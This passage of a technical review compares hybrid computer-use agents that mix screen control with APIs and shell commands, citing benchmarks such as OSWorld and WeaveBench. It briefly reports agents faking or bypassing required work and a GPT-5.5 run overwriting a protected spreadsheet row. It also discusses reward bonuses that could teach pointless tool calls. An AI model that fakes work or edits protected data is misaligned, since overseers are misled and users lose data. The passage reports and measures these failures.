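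Low-code and no-code tools also hide the choice of interface from the person who designs the workflow. To process online orders, for example, the designer might drag a "Payment Gateway" block onto a canvas and connect it to a "Shipping Service" block. The platform turns both into API calls, and it can insert a GUI agent where a step involves checking a field in an old system. The drawback is that if a workflow stops after a website redesign, its designer may not know that any of it relied on a screen.

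Zhang and colleagues also give criteria for choosing:

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, well-documented APIs | API | Speed and reliability |
| Speed is critical | API | Direct calls have less overhead |
| Access needs tight control | API | A limited set of operations |
| Old or proprietary software | GUI | No new integration needed |
| Checking what appears on screen | GUI | The agent can look at it directly |
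| Drawing and other graphical work | GUI | Imitates how people use the tools |
| APIs cover only part of the job | Hybrid | Calls for data-heavy steps, the screen for the rest |
| APIs are likely to improve | Hybrid | Steps can move from the screen to new APIs |

These are reasonable defaults, but CLI agents won in visual design and CAD in the 440-task comparison, which contradicts the row on graphical work. The row on tight control holds only for agents whose access tokens grant narrow permissions.

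### CoAct-1: a planner with two specialists

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) implements the orchestrator pattern with three agents. The orchestrator, which runs OpenAI's o3, plans the task but never operates the computer directly. It assigns each subtask either to a programmer, which writes and runs Python or shell scripts, or to a GUI operator, which clicks and types. The programmatic interface is arbitrary code execution, so developers don't have to prepare functions for each application.

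One subtask goes as follows:

1. The orchestrator picks the programmer or the GUI operator and passes on what it needs, such as a file path.
2. The chosen agent works in its own loop, for up to 20 rounds of code or 25 screen actions.
3. Another model condenses the record of that work into a short summary.
4. The orchestrator receives the summary and a new screenshot, and the system clears the specialist's memory.

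Clearing the memory keeps old details from distracting the specialists, but it makes the orchestrator depend on the summary. If the programmer skips an unreadable file and the summary includes only "extracted the sales figures", the orchestrator cannot detect the omission.

CoAct-1 scored 60.76% on OSWorld, against 55.98% for the best GUI agent in the comparison. Song and colleagues also ran it with one specialist at a time:

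| Version | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer only | 35.73% | 1.14 |
| GUI operator only | 50.68% | 11.20 |
| Both | 60.76% | 10.15 |

Step counts are a rough measure, because a whole script can count as one step and the averages cover only successful runs. CoAct-1 averaged 10.15 steps and another agent, GTA-1, averaged 15.22. But the GUI-only version of CoAct-1 averaged 11.20, so most of the difference from GTA-1 comes from something other than the scripts. The gain in success is more convincing. It was largest in office work, where the score rose from 43.5% with the GUI operator alone to 64.8% with the hybrid. On the 24 operating-system tasks, however, the hybrid passed one task fewer than the GUI operator alone.

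Performance depends heavily on the orchestrator. When Song and colleagues replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini in that role, the success rate fell to 43.43%, lower than that of the GUI operator alone. Choosing the wrong specialist can evidently reduce success by more than having two specialists improves it.

### UFO2: a specialist for each application

UFO2, the Windows agent with the picture-in-picture desktop, divides the work by application. A HostAgent breaks the request into subtasks, opens the programs they need, and starts an AppAgent for each program. Excel's AppAgent, for instance, has Excel's help documents and can call Excel's functions or operate the screen. The AppAgents share intermediate results through a common record, so one can read a figure from a spreadsheet and another can enter it in a web form.

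For each operation, UFO2 prefers a native API call if one would have the same effect as the clicks. If the call fails or no suitable function exists, it uses the GUI. Developers add a function by registering its name, its inputs and the application it belongs to.

The screen side combines two sources of information about controls:

1. UFO2 asks Windows' accessibility interface for the visible, enabled controls, along with their types, labels and positions.
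2. OmniParser-v2 looks for controls in the screenshot, which can reveal buttons that the application draws itself and doesn't report to Windows.
3. UFO2 compares the two lists. It drops a control found in the screenshot if its box overlaps a Windows control by more than 10%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.
4. The model chooses among the remaining controls through set-of-marks.

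Zhang and colleagues' UFO2 paper shows why the second source was necessary. They tested a basic version that used only Windows' own control data on Windows Agent Arena, a benchmark of 154 tasks. More than 62% of its failures came from controls it couldn't detect.

They then compared the basic version, which also had no API calls, with the full system:

| Agent | Model | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld-W (49 tasks) |
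|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI's computer-use model | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| Basic UFO2 | GPT-4o | 23.4% | 16.3% |
| Full UFO2 | GPT-4o | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| Basic UFO2 | o1 | 25.3% | 16.3% |
| Full UFO2 | o1 | 30.5% | 32.7% |

APIs can explain only part of the gain, because the researchers added none for Windows Agent Arena. The improvement there must come from better detection of controls and from the documents and past runs that the full system consults. On OSWorld-W, a Windows version of OSWorld, they added APIs for three office applications, and GPT-4o completed 14 tasks instead of eight. The APIs probably explain part of that larger jump, but the other two changes were also present.

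### UltraCUA: one model that learns both

CoAct-1 and UFO2 coordinate existing models. *UltraCUA* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) instead trains a single model, in 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, to mix clicks and tool calls.

The researchers first collected hundreds of tools from three sources. Software documentation supplied keyboard shortcuts, such as the one that opens the color theme menu in VS Code, which became `vscode.set_theme()`. Open-source agents supplied finished functions, including one that fills many spreadsheet cells at once. The third source was a coding agent. When it solved a subtask with a script, another model turned the script into a reusable function and tested it, an early case of agents writing their own tools. Some of the resulting tools still operate the GUI, such as a function that presses Ctrl+K and Ctrl+T, while others bypass it, such as one that edits a settings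 file.

The team also needed practice tasks with a reliable way to tell whether the agent had succeeded. It generated them in two directions:

- For about 4,000 tasks, it started with the checker. The researchers combined small checking programs, such as one for a web address and one for a file, and a model invented a task that would satisfy both. One result was to open the Python documentation and download the PDF tutorial.
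- For about 13,000 tasks, it started with the screen. Agents wandered through applications, and a model proposed something to do in each state they reached. Another agent judged whether later attempts succeeded.

Training had two stages. In the supervised stage, the models imitated 26,800 successful runs by a stronger system, in which o3 planned and a separate model located the controls. The models also learned to keep notes on their progress, file paths and extracted values, so that they wouldn't lose them when switching between tools and clicks. Training the 7B model without these notes lowered its score from 27.0% to 25.4%.

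The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for a run τ was:

*R*(τ) = *R*_env(τ) + *R*_tool(τ)

*R*_env is 1 for success and −1 for failure. *R*_tool is 0.3 if the run succeeded and included a tool call, and 0 otherwise. To keep training useful, the team sampled tasks that the model had solved in 40% to 80% of earlier attempts.

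The 7B model made fewer tool calls after this stage, even though a bonus for any tool call could teach a model to add pointless ones. Failed tasks with tool calls fell from 122 to 66, so the model seems to have learned mainly to leave out harmful calls.

The ablation, a test that switches parts off, separates the effect of the tools from that of the training. These figures are for the 7B model on OSWorld, with up to 15 steps:

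| Version | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, GUI only | 23.4% | 9.31 |
| After supervised training, tools off | 25.1% | 9.24 |
| After supervised training, tools on | 27.0% | 8.46 |

So about half of the 3.6-point gain remained with the tools off. Reinforcement learning raised the score further, to 28.9%. The 32B model went from 33.3% to 41.0% over both stages. Yang and colleagues found that tools had a larger effect in the stronger system that produced the training runs, where adding them raised success from 44.0% to 48.2%.

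The checking programs for the 4,000 tasks came from OSWorld, which was also the main test, so the models could have adapted to the kinds of results that OSWorld checks. However, they also improved on Windows without any Windows training. The 7B model scored 21.7% there, compared with 18.1% for the model it started from.

### HybridCUA: clicks and commands in one format

A model with shell access may not be able to use it effectively. In *HybridCUA*, Chen and colleagues added shell access to four existing agents, and all four scored lower on OSWorld, by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. One of them, EvoCUA-32B, used the shell in only 0.15% of its steps.

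Their own model, HybridCUA-9B, writes every action on the computer as a shell command. A click becomes a short Python program that moves the mouse, and it goes in the same command format as a program that edits a file. A single action can therefore do both. In an essay-formatting task, the agent closed a menu and then reopened the saved document to check its font size and line spacing, much like this:

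```bash
python3 -c "import pyautogui; pyautogui.press('esc')"
python3 check_format.py essay.docx
```

The first line operates the screen and the second reads a file. After supervised training on the same runs, a version with one shared format scored 46.0%, compared with 38.8% for a version with separate tools for the screen and the shell.

The supervised training used 5,023 runs of three types. The GUI runs came from an existing collection. A stronger model produced the shell runs using guides to each application. In some of the mixed runs, that model chose freely between the interfaces. The others were GUI runs by the same model with parts rewritten as commands, and the team kept only those that still worked when replayed. Training on all three types worked better than training on the mixed runs alone, which gave 41.0%.

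For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues wanted to teach when the shell is worth using. They prepared 3,000 tasks and made 16 attempts at each with the screen alone, 16 with the shell alone and 16 with both. Comparing success rates, and step counts where success was close, gave each task a label for whether the shell offered a clear advantage. The reward was then:

*R*(τ) = *R*_acc + 0.1 *R*_CLI

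*R*_acc measures task completion. *R*_CLI is 1 if the run succeeded and used the shell exactly when the label called for it, and 0 otherwise. Unlike UltraCUA's bonus, it gives no credit for a needless command. A separate penalty applies only to the action in which a shell command failed, so that errors are penalized even in successful runs.

The researchers trained a GUI-only version on the same reinforcement learning tasks, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons:

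| Stage | Screen only | Screen and shell |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% in 31.6 steps | 18.4% in 22.1 steps |
| After supervised training | 44.2% in 26.3 steps | 46.0% in 19.8 steps |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.4% in 22.1 steps | 53.6% in 14.0 steps |

Before training, access to the shell cut the model's success rate by more than half and made its runs shorter because they failed early. After training, shell access raised the success rate by 3.2 points and saved eight steps per task. The trained model used the shell for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks and screen actions for 74% of its steps in Chrome. Although it had trained only on Linux, on Windows it wrote commands for PowerShell, Windows' own command line, and scored 36.0%, compared with 32.0% for the original model.

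Newer hybrids have surpassed these scores. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified for a 27-billion-parameter model that mixes screen actions and shell commands. They also built a much larger supply of training tasks, partly from instructional videos, so the second interface doesn't account for all of the improvement.

### One task through both interfaces

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up first-quarter sales from three regional files, make a bar chart, and submit the total and the chart through head office's web form. A hybrid agent might work like this:

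| Step | Interface | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | Read the files, add up 48,210, create a workbook with a chart | A script reads every row exactly, without scrolling |
| 2 | **Switch to screen** | Open the workbook and see only two bars | The chart's appearance is visible only once an application draws it |
| 3 | Screen | Close the workbook without saving | An open copy could overwrite the repair |
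| 4 | **Switch to code** | Extend the chart's data range to the third region | This changes one exact value |
| 5 | **Switch to screen** | Reopen the workbook and see three bars | The earlier picture is out of date |
| 6 | Screen | Fill in the web form and attach the workbook | The form has no API |
| 7 | Screen | Get the user's approval and click Submit | Head office will act on the figures |
| 8 | **Switch to email API** | Read the confirmation and compare its total with 48,210 | The email is a separate record with an exact value |

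The agent could have found the missing region in step 2 with a script that read the chart's data range, but only if it had thought to check the range. Looking at the chart can reveal a fault the agent wasn't looking for. A GUI-only agent could also do the whole task, but it would have to copy figures from three files by eye or with many clicks.

Each of the four switches can fail in a different way. If the agent skips step 3, the spreadsheet program may save its old copy over the repaired file. If the browser freezes in step 7, the agent may not be able to determine whether it submitted the form.

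### Stale state after a switch

Stale state is information that was correct when the agent collected it but no longer is. An ordinary GUI agent has this problem too, but its next screenshot usually corrects it. A hybrid agent may make several changes through code or named controls before it looks at the screen again. Any of those changes can open a dialog that covers a button whose position the agent remembers.

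Wang and colleagues built Hybrid Computer Use, which gives an agent three channels: its own code and shell tools, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard input. The model picks a channel for each call, without an orchestrator. Just before an action, the software checks named controls and the window layout for changes, whichever channel caused them. For example, if an action on a named control opens a dialog over a button, the software blocks a click based on a screenshot taken before the dialog opened. The layout check covers the desktop's size, the visible windows and their stacking order, the active window, and the windows at the target point.

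In the tests with GPT-5.4 and the written guide, 88 of 10,783 calls to the accessibility and screen tools (under 1%) ended in this kind of stale error. These errors affected up to one run in 12.

After an action on named controls, the agent gets a list of changes by default but can ask for a screenshot instead. With the guide, GPT-5.4 accepted the list in 87% of these calls, so it often didn't need a new screenshot.

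These checks cover only controls and windows, so they miss some stale information. If a script changes a workbook that is open in another program, the window may look the same, and a click in it would probably pass the checks. The agent that overwrote its own correct Word document in *WeaveBench* had this problem. A designer can guard against it by comparing the file's last modification time with the time the program opened it, or by making the agent close a document before a script edits it.

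The comparison system for Hybrid Computer Use was CUA Driver, an open-source interface that also offers all three channels. The results therefore measure how well the channels work together more than the value of having them:

| Test and model | CUA Driver | Hybrid Computer Use |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 65.6% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7% | 71.6% |
| OSWorld, Grok 4.7 | 67.9% | 74.7% |
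| OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.7% | 67.6% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* with partial credit, GPT-6 Astra | 68.8% | 72.4% |

With the new interface, GPT-6 Astra also took 38 minutes per task on *OSWorld 2.0* instead of 48, at the same cost of about $10. It fully completed 32.4% of the tasks, compared with 31.5% with the old interface, a difference of one task. Gemini's large gain came mostly from tasks on which it had run out of steps with CUA Driver.

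### Doing the same thing twice

A second interface gives an agent another way to continue after an error, and models that choose which interface to use often take it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, when a desktop tool returned an error, GPT-5.4 switched to a different channel on its next call 37% of the time, Grok 4.7 did so 33% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 25%, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so only 2% of the time.

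Switching to the GUI after an API call fails is harmless if the failed call had no effect. But if `create_event` times out after the calendar has saved the meeting, an agent that turns to the GUI will create a second one. Many services let an API caller attach a unique code to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. That protection fails here because the agent repeats the request by clicking in a browser, which doesn't send the code.

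Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of calls return an error, and that in 25% of those errors the action took effect anyway. An agent that always falls back to the other interface would then duplicate the action in 10 of every 1,000 tasks. If the agent first checks whether the meeting already exists, and detects an existing one 90% of the time, the number drops to one in 1,000.

Hybrid Computer Use distinguishes between input that definitely never reached the application and input that may have had an effect. In the first case, the agent can try again immediately through either interface. In the second, it should inspect the calendar before doing anything else. A rule like UFO2's, which turns to the GUI when an API call fails, needs the same distinction for any action that the agent shouldn't repeat.

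Batches can cause duplicates as well. If the third of five actions fails and the agent restarts the batch, it repeats the first two, so the agent has to know which actions have already completed.

### Checking through the other interface

Checking work through the same interface can repeat the original mistake. If a script writes a total to the wrong cell and then reads that cell back, the value will match. Viewing the sheet in the GUI could show that the total is under the wrong heading. A script can also check work done in the GUI. Searching for the saved file would have shown that the Audacity export was missing.

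To some extent, agents already divide looking from acting in this way. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 used the screen channel in many of Wang and colleagues' tasks. In 29% to 31% of those tasks, they used it only to take screenshots and operated the application through its named controls. HybridCUA-9B used the shell for 98.4% of the steps where it checked results, but used the screen for most steps where it adjusted positions and the result had to look right.

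The best way to check an agent's work depends on where its actions leave evidence. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding a film in a phone app, looking up its release details and emailing a summary, which the last screenshot can't fully confirm. Its benchmark for phone agents instead checks sent emails, system settings, files and calendar events, and combines several checks when a task has several effects.

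An agent that checks its work through another interface also has to make sure it is reading the same data. A script that reads the file on disk misses unsaved changes in an open window, so the agent has to save first, or it may try to fix work that was already correct.

### Which interface should come first?

Several laboratories say in their technical papers that agents should generally try programmatic interfaces first. Microsoft's UFO2 calls an API when there is one equivalent to the GUI action. In PhoneHarness, from Tencent's Hunyuan laboratory, the agent should use a reliable command or structured tool if it can, and hand a limited subtask to a GUI model if it needs to navigate an app by sight. The subtitle of *StateAct*, "Program State, before Pixels", expresses the same preference.

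The results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the order. PhoneHarness passed 75.0% of the tasks in its own benchmark, 12.9 percentage points more than the best alternative Li and colleagues tested, but the alternatives also differed in their models and tools. With StateAct's design, a 31-billion-parameter model rose from 66.9% to 81.1% on OSWorld-Verified and from 7.6% to 43.2% on *OSWorld 2.0*, but the design also includes the independent final checker.

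Hybrid Computer Use, from Microsoft Research, sets no general order for using its channels. Its written guide explains what each channel does well and leaves the choice to the model. In a later release, agents were instructed to send all mouse and keyboard input through the accessibility and screen tools. GPT-5.4 went from 15.1 shell commands per OSWorld task to 8.5, and its score rose from 65.8% to 70.1%. The release contained other improvements, so these results don't show that running fewer shell commands raises the score.

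A fixed order may also suit some models better than others, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to use different channels and both did better than with CUA Driver.

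## How much does a second interface help?

Researchers can measure how much a second interface helps by giving one model the same tasks with the GUI alone, with a programmatic interface alone, and with both. Comparing a hybrid agent with another team's GUI agent is less informative because the two usually also differ in their models and training.

Let *G*, *A* and *H* be the success rates with the GUI, with the programmatic interface, and with both. The gain from having both is then:

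gain = *H* − max(*G*, *A*)

A hybrid agent can get this gain by choosing the better interface for each task, or by combining the two in tasks it couldn't finish with either one alone. We can sometimes tell which from the three rates. An agent that only chose between interfaces could pass at most *G* + *A* of the tasks, and would reach that limit only if no task could be done through both interfaces. If *H* is higher than that, the agent must have combined the interfaces in some tasks or had better luck in the hybrid runs.

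### Browsing and web APIs

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of several kinds of website. It compared three agents, all using GPT-4o. The browsing agent read each page's accessibility tree and clicked and typed in a browser. The API agent wrote Python code that called the websites' APIs. The hybrid agent could do either at each step.

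| Site | API endpoints | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks on several sites | | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

The hybrid agent scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the API agent overall, but the gain was very uneven. Adding a browser to the API agent raised its score by only about half a point on GitLab, the map and the shop. Most of the improvement came from the forum and the shop's administration pages. On the forum, the hybrid's 51.9% is far above 29.3%, the sum of the other two agents' rates, so it probably combined the interfaces in many of those tasks.

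One administration task was to delete all the negative reviews of a product. The API had no useful function for reviews, so the API agent failed. The browsing agent failed too, because finding the product and working through its reviews took too many steps. The hybrid agent got the product page's address through the API, opened the page in the browser, and deleted the reviews there.

Missing functions were the API agent's main problem. In a sample of 100 tasks, Song and colleagues judged that 50 were impossible through the APIs alone. The agent completed 33 of the other 50. The forum, a simplified copy of Reddit, originally had an API with 18 endpoints and no way to vote on a post. The researchers had already added 13 endpoints, which raised the agent's success rate there from 9.4% to 18.9%. How much a browser helps an API agent therefore depends partly on how complete the API is.

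GPT-4o was also poor at using the web by current standards. The hybrid agent beat the browsing agent by 24.1 points, but a newer model would be better at browsing, which would leave less room for improvement. Part of the 24.1-point gap may come from code itself, since the browsing agent couldn't write programs to sort or count what it found.

### Smaller gains on the desktop

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in 10 open-source desktop applications, including VS Code, Blender and the flashcard program Anki. Every application had an MCP server. The model passed 70.7% of the tasks in the GUI version of the test, 53.2% with MCP tools alone, and 75.1% with both, a gain of 4.5 points over the GUI version.

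The gain came mostly from longer tasks, as measured by the number of GUI steps a person needed:

| Steps for a person | Tasks | GUI | MCP tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

These percentages mean that the agent passed nine more tasks with both interfaces than with the GUI alone, seven of them in the longest group. Speed may explain much of this difference. Each attempt was limited to five minutes, and timeouts caused 18.6% of the failures in the GUI version but only 2.1% in the hybrid version. A longer limit might have narrowed the gap.

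The GUI version could also run shell commands, so the 4.5 points measure what MCP tools added to an agent that already had a programmatic interface. The gain over a pure GUI agent could be larger. Missing functions also limited how much the tools could help a hybrid agent. In *MCPWorld*, they accounted for 48.4% of the failures with MCP tools alone.

In October 2025, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, added 158 MCP tools to OSWorld and tested several models on 361 of its tasks. They compared the GUI alone with the GUI plus tools, but did not test the tools alone. These are averages of three runs with up to 50 steps per task:

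| Model | GUI | GUI and MCP tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gained the most. Both were weak at operating the screen in this harness but capable of using tools. Qwen2.5-VL was about as weak on the screen but gained almost nothing, and its runs became longer with tools. A second interface seems to help most when a model is much better at using it than the first one.

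As in *MCPWorld*, the tools helped more on harder tasks. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude Sonnet 4 passed none through the GUI alone and 16.7% with tools. The tools also reduced the average number of steps, from 44.8 to 32.1 for o3 and from 24.7 to 20.1 for Claude.

The tools probably suited these tasks better than an ordinary tool server would. The researchers had o3 write programs to solve OSWorld's own tasks, turned 72 of the successful programs into tools, and added 192 tools from existing servers. They then removed duplicates and tools that were useful for only one task, leaving the final 158. Even with these tools, Claude gained only 3.2 points.

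In September 2026, *CUA-Universe* reported a larger effect on 244 single-application OSWorld tasks. The researchers' own model passed 41 more tasks, a gain of 16.8 percentage points, when it had a command-line tool as well as the screen. Both setups used the same instructions and verifiers, but the one with the command-line tool also included the location of the task's input file, which may have saved the model some searching.

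### Tasks chosen because they need both

Li and colleagues' *WeaveBench* includes only tasks that require both the GUI and programmatic work, 114 in all. In one type of task, the agent plays a desktop game to find a bug, corrects the game's source code, and plays again to check the repair. In another, it reads a monitoring dashboard, edits a server's configuration file, and returns to the dashboard to see whether the errors have stopped.

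Agents often switch between the interfaces in these tasks. In the best run for each task, the medians were 76 tool calls and 16 switches between the GUI and the command line or code.

The researchers then removed one interface at a time, keeping the model and the tasks the same:

| Interface | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI only | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
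| CLI only | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Both | 18.4% | 22.8% | 33.3% | 35.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 passed two tasks with only the GUI, four with only the CLI and 40 with both. Choosing the better interface for each task could account for at most six of the 40, so at least 34 required combining the two.

This is the largest gain in any of these studies, and it follows directly from how the researchers chose the tasks. Agents with one interface will fail nearly all tasks in a set limited to those that need both. The gap shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are in ordinary work. The tasks do have some connection to real problems, since for 91 of the 114 the researchers could point to a public post, such as a bug report or a forum question, describing the difficulty.

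Tasks also differ in how much they need both interfaces. Every task requires at least one screenshot and one structured file, and for 11 tasks these outputs are the only reason the agent needs both. In one task, the agent had to make 12 desktop settings match a policy. It changed most of them with shell commands, because clicking through them would have been slow, and used the settings editor largely to take the required screenshots. Someone who only wanted the right settings might not need the GUI at all.

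Other tasks depend more heavily on both interfaces. To find the cause of a crash in a small web server, the agent has to trace the program from the command line and compare several live panels in a debugger. In 50 of the 114 tasks, Li and colleagues found at least two kinds of operation that needed the GUI and at least two that needed the command line or code.

The GUI-only results may be too low for another reason. The researchers attribute them to screenshots filling the model's context (the limited amount of text and images it can process at once) before the task ended. A harness that deleted old screenshots might have done better, although the agent would still have had no way to do the programmatic part.

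### Solving OSWorld without looking

The same researchers found almost the opposite on OSWorld. They dropped eight tasks that needed login details and ran GPT-5.5 on the rest, once as a CLI agent and once as a GUI agent. The CLI agent worked through shell commands and code, controlled the browser with a program, and never saw the screen. The GUI agent had screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

The CLI agent passed 79.1% of the tasks in an average of 14.3 steps, and the GUI agent passed 77.3% in an average of 29.0. The CLI agent did better even in the image editor GIMP, where it passed 57.7% of the tasks and the GUI agent passed 42.3%. The GUI agent did better in the word processor LibreOffice Writer (87.0% against 78.3%) and on tasks that involved several applications (83.7% against 79.2%).

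The two success rates add up to 156.4%, so at least 56.4% of the tasks must have been passed by both agents. Either interface is therefore enough for most OSWorld tasks. Epoch AI earlier estimated that terminal commands could do all or much of the work in about 45% of the tasks, a figure that now looks low.

Bowen Wang had reported a similar experiment in May 2026, in *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026). Wang put two coding agents inside OSWorld-Verified's virtual machines and gave them the tasks without any special setup for controlling the GUI:

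| Model and harness | Benchmark's score | After an audit | Same model as a GUI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 54.0% | 71.8% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 49.9% | 68.5% | 78.0% |

The coding agents trailed the GUI agents by 24.7 and 28.1 points on the benchmark's own scores. The audit removed most of that difference, but Wang gives no audited scores for the GUI agents, so the last two columns are not strictly comparable.

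The scoring method matters this much because an OSWorld verifier may check for the exact state that a GUI agent would leave behind. An agent that achieves the user's goal another way can fail the check. Li and colleagues avoided this by having an AI judge inspect the virtual machine and decide whether each agent had done what the user wanted, regardless of method. The judge accepted some correct files that the original verifiers had rejected. It also rejected some image edits that the verifiers had accepted, including ones that left the picture unchanged.

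GPT-5.5 was both the judge and the model being judged, although people reviewed the judge's reasoning for both agents. The judge may also have scored the GUI agent slightly too low on impossible tasks, because it could miss a refusal that appeared only on the screen. The 1.8-point difference between the agents is too small to show that either interface is better.

These results make a high OSWorld score even weaker evidence of skill with a mouse than Epoch AI's review suggested. To measure that skill, testers have to remove the shell and any other means of running code. The overlap also limits what a hybrid agent can gain on OSWorld, because a second interface adds little when the first can already do the task. This could be one reason Claude Sonnet 4 gained so little from the MCP tools.

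Phones show a similar pattern. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* found that a command-line agent can do 103 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard benchmark for phone agents. The other 13 require the GUI, so an agent without it can score at most 88.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, working in Claude Code without the screen, passed 80.9% of the 103 tasks, or 71.8% of the whole benchmark.

In *OpenComputer*, GUI agents did better than the CLI agent even on terminal-friendly tasks, so the OSWorld result does not extend to all desktop software. The CLI agent was faster, averaging 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the GUI.

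### Having both interfaces but using them badly

An agent with two interfaces can choose the wrong one and fail a task that an agent with one interface completes. Song and colleagues asked agents to find the email address of the person who had made the most changes to a GitLab project. The API agent found it with one call to a function that lists a project's contributors. The hybrid agent had the same function, but it tried to count each person's changes in the browser and ran out of steps.

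Too many tools can also hurt performance. The *OSWorld-MCP* harness normally showed a model only the tools for the application it was using. When Jia and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its success rate with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Shuffling the order of the tool descriptions raised it to 22.7%, so some of these differences may have little to do with how useful the tools are.

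The researchers also measured how well models decided when to use a tool. People first marked the tasks in which a tool would save effort. The "tool invocation rate" is the share of all tasks that a model completed while also choosing correctly, by using a tool in the marked tasks and avoiding tools in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate, 36.3%, which they consider low.

However, this rate can't exceed the success rate, which was 43.3%. Claude made the right choice in about 84% of the tasks it completed. The rate is therefore low mostly because Claude failed many tasks, and it doesn't show whether a poor choice of interface caused those failures.

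The harness can matter almost as much as the second interface. Li and colleagues ran two models on *WeaveBench* in four harnesses, adding the same tools for controlling the GUI to each:

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Codex | 13.2% | 35.1% |

Each model did best in its own company's harness and succeeded less than half as often in the rival company's. Opus 4.7 lost 28.0 points when it moved from Claude Code to Codex, nearly as much as the 31.6 points it had gained from the second interface in OpenClaw. The researchers suggest that models are sensitive to tool format, instruction style and how the harness organizes the agent loop. A company that gives an agent both interfaces in an unfamiliar harness could lose most of the benefit.

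The reasoning setting also made a large difference. With the same two interfaces in OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 passed 10.5% of the tasks on low reasoning and 33.3% on high.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (August 2026) shows how much agents can gain from better organization. Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 51.8% of *WeaveBench* in Claude Code alone. The researchers then added a manager that keeps a list of remaining work and gives each subtask to an agent with either GUI or command-line tools. A separate auditor checks the result before the manager marks the subtask complete. The same model then passed 80.7%, using 2.3 times as many tokens.

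In one task, the original agent kept returning to an unresponsive dialog for more than 400 steps. In the new arrangement, the manager recorded the failure and sent later agents to collect the missing evidence another way. The 80.7% can be fairly compared with the 51.8%, because both runs had the same administrator privileges, but not with Opus 4.7's 41.2%, because the official *WeaveBench* runs lacked those privileges.

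The failures on *WeaveBench* also suggest that agents have more trouble managing a long job than operating either interface. Among 1,735 failed runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, fewer than 4% failed mainly because the agent misread the screen. Stopping too early accounted for 18.0%. The most common broad category was faking or bypassing required work, which the benchmark's judge looks for. In a wider set of 13 models, losing track of a change between the two interfaces caused 4.0% of the failures.

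### Different models, different habits

Models with access to the same interfaces can use them very differently. *OSWorld 2.0* found that, across its 108 long workflows, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, API calls or file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to this kind of programmatic work and about 37% to the GUI.

MiniMax M3 switched most often between the two styles without settling on either. The switching used 24% of its budget, and the model scored zero on 45% of the tasks, the highest share in the main comparison. Opus 4.7 scored zero on 31% and GPT-5.5 on 19%.

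*WeaveBench* calls these patterns descriptive, so they don't establish that switching causes failure. The study had one run per model and couldn't separate a model's style from its ability. A weak model may switch because whatever it tries doesn't work. The best runs switched a median of 16 times, so an agent can switch often and still succeed when each switch has a purpose.

Neither of the two stronger models' styles was clearly better. GPT-5.5 had fewer zero scores, but Opus 4.7 fully completed more workflows when both models batched their actions. They also made different mistakes. In one workflow, the agent had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet while new messages changed the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7, which generally stays closer to the visible interface, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval in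 Salesforce.

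## Will better models or better APIs make hybrids unnecessary?

Adding a second interface would no longer help if GUI agents stopped needing APIs or API agents stopped needing the screen. Better models could bring about the first change, because GUI agents can reach almost everything and fail mostly through mistakes. Better tools could bring about the second, since API agents fail largely when the functions they need are missing.

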